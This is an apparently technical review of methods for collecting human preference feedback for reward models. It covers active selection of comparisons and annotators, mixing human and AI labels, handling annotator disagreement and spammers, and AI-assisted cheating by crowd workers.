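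Oh and colleagues' rule and Melikidze and colleagues' new rules all favour large gaps, but only the new rules clearly beat random selection. This may be because Melikidze and colleagues used thirty different models, which produce some very good and some very poor responses, so there were large gaps to find. Oh and colleagues used several responses from one model, which are likely to be more alike. The two teams also estimated the gaps differently. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their null result does not show that other active rules would fail.

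Zhao and Jun's success with close pairs does not necessarily contradict the case for large gaps, because they had a different goal. They wanted a reward model to rank every pair in a collection correctly, and it is most likely to get close pairs wrong. In a separate test, they used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two AI judges favoured their method over all five alternatives on average, although some of the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

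The cost of an answer also affects whether selection is worthwhile. Twenty times the computing time is hard to justify when an AI judge can label more random pairs cheaply. But if each answer costs $16 in lawyer's time, avoiding a few hundred unnecessary comparisons could pay for a lot of computing.

These four tests compared their methods with random selection and other rules for preference data, but not with QASCA, CrowdDQS or Kobren and colleagues' survival-based method. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to the classic setting, since it asks a crowd only about the actions the program is most uncertain about. Any benefit from applying the classic systems to preference comparisons is still an inference from their results on other labelling jobs. CrowdDQS would need gold comparisons with answers that nearly everyone accepts, and a survival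 model would need to estimate whether long or difficult responses make annotators leave.

### Choosing who answers

The basic Bradley-Terry formula treats all annotators alike. A common extension multiplies the score gap by a consistency figure β for each annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

An annotator whose β is zero chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the output with the higher score. Liu and colleagues also let β vary by topic, so the same person can be reliable about music and unreliable about law.

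Their program calculates how much each available combination of comparison and annotator would increase the determinant of the information matrix. It chooses the combination with the largest increase, asks that annotator to make the comparison, and re-estimates the reward model with the new answer. In practice it selects 50 or 100 combinations at once, because recalculating after every answer is slow. In one simulation, choosing 1,000 comparisons took 1,001 seconds one at a time and 28 seconds in batches of 50.

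Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative. For a given pair of outputs, an answer provides information in proportion to β²*p*(1 − *p*):

| Annotator's β | Close pair (gap of 0.5) | Clear pair (gap of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.02 |

The most consistent annotator is by far the best choice for the close pair. On the clear pair, that annotator would pick the better output 99.8% of the time, so the answer reveals almost nothing. An annotator with a β of 1 would pick the better output 88% of the time, and how often such annotators pick the worse one helps show how large the gap is. This works only if annotators make fewer mistakes as the gap grows. If someone instead clicks at random one time in ten, whatever the outputs, those mistakes reveal nothing about the gap.

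Liu and colleagues used PRISM, in which people from many backgrounds rated chatbot responses, for their test on real data. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons, and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics. After training on 5,000 selected comparisons, each reward model picked the best of two to four responses to each prompt. The table shows the average human rating of each model's picks.

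| What the program chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the comparison and the annotator gave the best results, and Liu and colleagues report that the lead over random selection was statistically significant. But the lead was only 1.0 point at one batch size and 0.5 at the other. Random selection's own score differed by 0.6 between the two batch sizes, although batch size should not affect it. Choosing only the comparison did worse than random selection at both batch sizes, so these ratings provide no evidence that it helps on its own.

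The program also needs each group's β before it can choose. Liu and colleagues estimated these values from existing preference data, which a developer starting a new project would have to collect first. A stored dataset also contains only the original annotators' answers, so a developer would need a live trial to measure the gain from sending a comparison to someone else.

*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) tested the value of choosing which annotator to ask, using a conference recommendation problem. A program that could choose consistently earned more reward than one assigned annotators at random, which tried all the options about equally often and typically failed to find the best one.

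Developers can also estimate annotators' reliability after collecting their answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a loop much like Dawid and Skene's to estimate annotators' confusion matrices and the preferred output together. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons with more reliable support. The method requires several annotators to answer the same comparisons, and assumes that each comparison has a true preferred output.

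*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* says that noise often affects more than 20% of the labels in real preference datasets. If 90% of people prefer A to B but a random 20% of the answers are reversed, only 74% of the answers will favour A, and the reward model would learn a score gap of 1.0 instead of 2.2.

### Sending a comparison to a person or an AI judge

Asking an AI judge again is less useful than asking another person, because the judge is likely to repeat its mistakes. A developer can save money by using AI for most comparisons, but needs to find the ones it gets wrong.

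Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for these mistakes with a reward model. Their method has five steps:

1. An AI judge labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. A program ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
4. The program reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement, and sends people the next group, where the disagreement is weaker.
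5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that the old model most agreed with. The process then repeats.

On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, GPT-4o matched the human label 74.7% of the time. With people labelling 6% of the comparisons, the reward model reached 89.6%. On a dataset of summaries, having people label 7% raised the figure from 78.8% to 88.0%.

Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels. Another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each model's responses with those of the model before preference training:

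| Source of the labels | Win rate, helpful and harmless | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with some random comparisons labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with the selected comparisons labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected human labels produced better results than having people label everything. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method filters out noisy answers, including those from people.

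Having people check a random 6% of GPT-4o's labels could not have helped much, because if GPT-4o is wrong about a quarter of the time, this corrects only about 1.5% of the dataset. Xu and colleagues instead concentrated their 6% on a random quarter of the data, so people labelled about 24% of the comparisons in it. They then trained a reward model on that quarter and used it to label the rest.

Besides choosing the right comparisons, the method depends on repeating each human label several times in the training data and discarding doubtful AI labels. Without these two steps, accuracy on the helpful and harmless dataset was 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.7% with no human labels. Unless the random baseline used the same two steps, comparing the method with it therefore measured much more than the effect of choosing what people label.

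According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER looks for the best mix of human and AI labels by predicting how well a reward model would perform with different combinations. The paper's own method spends a limited budget for human labels on selected comparisons and trains on the AI's estimated probabilities for the rest.

According to *JABER* (2026), QUORUM divides a fixed budget between people and AI judges and can collect several judgments on the same item. *JABER* starts with an existing label and chooses the next check, allowing for biases that the annotators may share. For example, if people and AI judges both favour longer responses, their agreement is weak evidence that the longer response is better.

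*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) tested 15 combinations of human and AI budgets on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' responses. Its method did better on average than a competing design in all 15, and clearly better in 12. For each human budget, its relative advantage shrank as the number of AI judgments grew.

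## When disagreement is not error

Most classic methods assume that each question has one correct label, that workers make mistakes independently, and that a worker's skill stays the same across questions. These assumptions suit questions such as which of two films is older. Human feedback on AI outputs can violate all three. The first assumption matters most, because a program designed for one correct label treats every minority opinion as a mistake.

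### A minority that looks unreliable

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short replies and 30% prefer long ones. They compare pairs of replies, one short and one long, that are otherwise equally good, and each annotator picks the length they prefer 90% of the time. A developer runs Dawid and Skene's loop on their answers to find the "better" reply in each pair.

The loop starts from the majority vote, which mostly favours short replies. Annotators who prefer short replies therefore appear 90% accurate, and those who prefer long ones appear 10% accurate. Bayes' rule reverses the votes of annotators who are usually wrong, so the program treats a minority annotator's vote for the long reply as strong evidence for the short one. An annotator who picks long replies only 55% of the time would appear 45% accurate, and their vote would have almost no effect.

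If three annotators from the majority choose the short reply in a pair and two from the minority choose the long one, each of the five answers multiplies the odds in favour of the short reply by nine. The program therefore gives the short reply a posterior of 99.998%, despite the 3–2 split. The answers would fit equally well if the long replies were correct and 70% of annotators were unreliable. The loop settles on short replies only because it started from the majority vote.

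If the program also blocks workers who seem inaccurate, it stops collecting the minority's answers, which changes what a reward model learns. When everyone answers, 66% of the answers favour the short reply, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.66. Blocking the minority raises that share to 90% and the gap to 2.2. If the developer trains on the inferred labels, nearly all of which favour the short reply, training keeps widening the gap.

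The same procedure works well on the film question. Suppose 30% of workers confuse original films with their remakes and pick the wrong one 90% of the time. The pattern of answers and the weights are the same as before, but here reversing the minority's votes gives the right labels, as anyone can confirm from the release dates. The program cannot distinguish the two situations from the answers alone.

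### How much annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. Agreement between annotators was 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

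The researchers then checked samples of these pairs by hand to find out why people had disagreed. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
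| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row resembles the questions that the classic methods were designed for. There, some annotators miss an error that others catch, so an estimate of skill could help. It would do harm in most of the other rows.

More recent studies find that people with different backgrounds disagree in predictable ways. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. At least two people rated each of 1,761 responses on five-point scales. Their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, counting a 4 and a 5 as disagreement. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. But people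 within the same group also disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, where 0 is chance, so a program could not predict much about someone's answer from their group.

Hiring experts may not help either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions and scoring guide to rate 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews they explained the differences by their approach to treatment. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the patient engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.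 Three raters are too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, but a program would be wrong to treat any of these raters as careless.

### Removing spammers and losing dissenters

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether common reliability scores can separate spammers from people with unusual opinions. They needed datasets whose creators had identified spammers by other means, such as attention checks, and kept their answers. Of 22 datasets they considered, two qualified. One had 123 people judging the safety of chatbot conversations, including 19 spammers, and the other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers.

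One study scored every annotator with three methods based largely on agreement, then removed the lowest scorers. On the safety data, two of the methods were slightly better at identifying spammers than a baseline of removing no one, as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. They did best when they removed only the bottom 2–4%. On the survey, none of the three methods beat the baseline, and removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average answers further from those of the genuine annotators.

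Most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time, but the detection methods worked best against people who clicked at random. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the majority often enough to score well, while a careful annotator with unusual views does not. For opinion questions, failing an attention check is therefore a safer reason to remove someone than disagreeing with the majority.

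### Keeping the split

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as training language models to serve diverse preferences at the same time. One approach is to keep the distribution of answers instead of reducing each question to a single label. This takes more answers if the developer wants the split on a particular question. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

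1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e²* answers.

In the example, where 66% of answers favour the short reply, estimating that share with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 86 answers. Stopping when one reply leads by two votes requires 3.6 answers on average, but 55% of the comparisons would then end after two matching answers and look unanimous.

A reward model can learn the split from fewer answers per pair, because it can combine answers across similar pairs. One answer to each of 86 similar pairs provides roughly as much information about annotators' length preferences as 86 answers to one pair. This works only if the program draws annotators at random and keeps the answers of those who disagree.

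Ali and colleagues tested the effect of keeping all the ratings. They trained seven language models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways, and measured how much less toxic the models' responses became.

| How they handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
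| Kept only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote, without buying any more answers. It also gave the models more training examples, but averaging did nearly as well with only one rating per response, so the number of examples probably explains little of the difference. Another AI model scored the toxicity, and the test did not check whether the trained models reflected the raters' range of views.

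An ordinary reward model cannot represent such a range, even when it trains on every answer, because it gives each response a single score. If two responses get equal scores, people may all find them equally good or may be sharply divided over which is better. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict both the average score and how widely people's scores vary. They count a difference of less than 0.5 between two responses' scores as a tie and a difference of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. If the difference averages zero across people, with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of people would call the pair a tie. With a standard deviation of 3, only 13% would, while 31% would strongly prefer one response and 31% the other.

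These models picked the preferred response about as accurately as ordinary reward models and were better at recognising pairs that divide people. Given one divisive pair and one on which people agreed, they would correctly identify the divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The improvement is too small for a program to rely on when deciding which comparisons need more annotators.

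AI judges do not reflect disagreement among people either. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, and in 73% of the pairs with a clear human preference.

A language model can also be trained so that its written answers match the distribution of people's answers. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few researchers have tried this. One earlier method combines several models, each standing in for a community, and weights each by that community's size. It assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. The 2026 paper instead uses data on how people answered each question.

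### Modelling groups and individuals

A developer can also estimate preferences separately for different groups. Estimating a group's preference to within 10 percentage points takes up to 96 answers from that group. If the program assigns questions at random, it has to collect about 320 answers in total to get 96 from a group that makes up 30% of annotators, and about 1,920 for a group that makes up 5%. Recruiting directly from the group avoids most of the extra answers, but the developer must know in advance which groups matter.

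Ali and colleagues trained models on feedback from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings became less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The differences were about three to five percentage points. Since people in the same group often disagreed, a model trained on a group's ratings would still mispredict many of its members' ratings.

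Modelling individuals avoids this problem. If a person has a 90% chance of picking the kind of reply they like, the majority of three answers will identify their taste correctly 97% of the time. But measuring ten separate tastes this way would take about 30 answers from each person, and Ali and colleagues' participants rated only five responses each. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also objects that a method can take account of diversity and still select one response, discarding others that people would have accepted.

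### Asking about facts and preferences separately

Some disagreements disappear if the question is clearer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem, and the developer has to rewrite the instructions to fix it.

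Splitting a comparison into a factual question and a preference question also lets the program use the classic methods again. An annotator first says whether either response contains a false statement, then which one they prefer. The program can use gold questions and estimates of annotator skill for the first answer, and keep the second answer unchanged. This doubles the number of answers if everyone answers both parts. The cost is lower if the program stops asking the factual question once its answer is clear and continues to collect preferences at random.

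The division is not always clear. Whether a response would discourage a suicidal person from seeking help is a question about consequences, but raters cannot check the answer when they rate the response. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed both in what they expected to happen and in how much risk they would accept.

### Fairness constraints on assignment

In *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints*, Goel and Faltings (2018) built fairness into the assignment rule so that workers' mistakes would fall equally on the groups being judged. They tested it on a task in which workers predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years.

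Their program gives each worker a fixed chance of receiving any question. It chooses these chances to make the answers as accurate as possible, subject to three limits:

- The average price of an answer stays within the budget.
- No worker's chance exceeds a set maximum, such as 1%.
- The error rates for Black and white defendants differ by no more than a set amount.

The last limit works by balancing workers against each other. Suppose one worker wrongly predicts a new crime for 10% of white and 30% of Black defendants who do not reoffend, and another has the opposite rates. If each answers half the questions, this error rate is 20% for both groups, but the treatment of any one defendant still depends on which worker answers.

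Estimating these rates requires every worker to answer four types of gold question, one for each combination of group and outcome. Goel and Faltings used 20 of each type in most of their experiments, or 80 per worker. With 400 workers, that is 32,000 gold answers before the real labelling begins. The Mechanical Turk study that supplied their data had collected only 20,000 answers in total.

Their method matched the accuracy of a rule that ignored fairness, with smaller differences in error rates. But they simulated the workers' answers, using error rates estimated from 50 real answers per worker. With so few answers, some workers will seem biased in one direction or the other by chance, and the simulation treated these apparent biases as real. This probably made it easier to find workers whose biases cancelled out.

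Preferences have no error rate to equalise, and Goel and Faltings leave subjective questions for future work. The limit on each worker's share would still help, since it stops one person's taste from dominating the data, but it would not protect a minority. With 400 annotators and a maximum share of 1%, the program could give all the work to 100 people who like short replies. Protecting the 30% of annotators who like long ones would require a minimum share for them as a group.

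### Five copies of one answer

Balancing workers against each other fails when they all share the same bias. Goel and Faltings describe the earlier Mechanical Turk study, in which the crowd wrongly predicted new crimes more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was nearly as large as that of COMPAS, a program courts use for such predictions. Hiding the defendants' race from workers made little difference.

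AI tools are a newer source of shared mistakes. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded copying, pasting and typing during a short survey in July and August 2025, and asked participants whether they had used AI. They flagged probable AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants and estimates that about 9% used AI or other outside help.

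Other figures vary with what researchers count. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted to using language models in at least some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Fully automated answers seem much rarer. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that the company compared 10 platforms and found AI agents in at most 1% of responses on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* puts the figure for Mechanical Turk at 16%.

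In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds said they had noticed AI use. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors improving OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do that work.

Most of these studies looked at surveys or written answers, whereas a preference comparison may need only a click. In Xu and Malkin's study, participants flagged for AI use got a simple multiple-choice question right only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for the others, although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. The flagged participants may have used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. Rates of AI use in written answers are therefore a poor guide to how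 many comparisons come from AI.

When workers do copy from the same AI, the effect on the posterior can be large. Suppose five workers, each right 70% of the time, all answer yes to a yes/no question with equal priors. The posterior for yes is 98.6% if they worked independently, but it should be 70% if they all copied one chatbot that is right 70% of the time. If three more workers independently answer no, a program that counts eight separate answers gives yes a probability of 84%. Counting the five copies as one answer lowers that to 16%, which changes the label from yes to no.

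Partly shared mistakes also reduce the value of extra answers. If the correlation between any two workers' mistakes is ρ, then for estimating an average, *n* answers are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones.

If the correlation between answers is 0.2, five answers are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. At that correlation, collecting more answers can never provide the equivalent of more than five independent ones.

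Adaptive methods can make this worse. A rule that stops when one answer leads by two votes closes a question as soon as two copied answers arrive, so its accuracy is 70% instead of the 84.5% it would get from independent workers. Dawid and Skene's loop would also give the copiers extra weight because it relies on agreement.

Preventing AI use is difficult. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it and flagged none of them, compared with four of 50 who were not asked, but these numbers are too small to show that asking works. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using AI, and 29.4% gave irrelevant or one-word answers. In the main Mechanical Turk survey, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. A program could treat such a group as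 one worker until there is evidence that its members answer independently.

### Confident answers to questions that are too hard

The third assumption, that a worker's skill is stable, is doubtful even for repeated questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, people rated pairs of harmful prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Their two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

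In that dataset, removing inconsistent annotators made the labels stricter as well as less noisy. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper leaves open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

An annotator's skill also depends on the question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. An annotator who reliably spots bad summaries may be unable to spot a false step in a medical explanation, and may choose the explanation because it reads well.

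Suppose annotators pick the better response 95% of the time on ordinary questions, but on some specialist questions the worse response is more fluent and 80% of them prefer it. A program that has estimated their skill from ordinary questions assumes 95% accuracy on the specialist ones too. If three annotators all choose the worse response, which happens about half the time, the program assigns that response a posterior probability above 99.9% of being the better one. Stopping when one response leads by two votes takes only 2.9 answers on average, but it picks the worse response 94% of the time, and collecting more answers would raise that error rate.

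Agreement cannot reveal this kind of mistake, and gold questions reveal it only if they are as hard as the real ones, so someone with the right expertise has to write them. The developer could also let annotators say they cannot judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that adding "I don't know" to surveys changes the distribution of answers dramatically. This option would remove some guesses, but annotators who find the fluent answer convincing would have no reason to choose it. For questions where a fluent answer misleads annotators, the developer needs fact-checking or an expert, at a price closer to the $16 a judgment in *JudgmentBench* than to the half cent that Zheng and colleagues paid.
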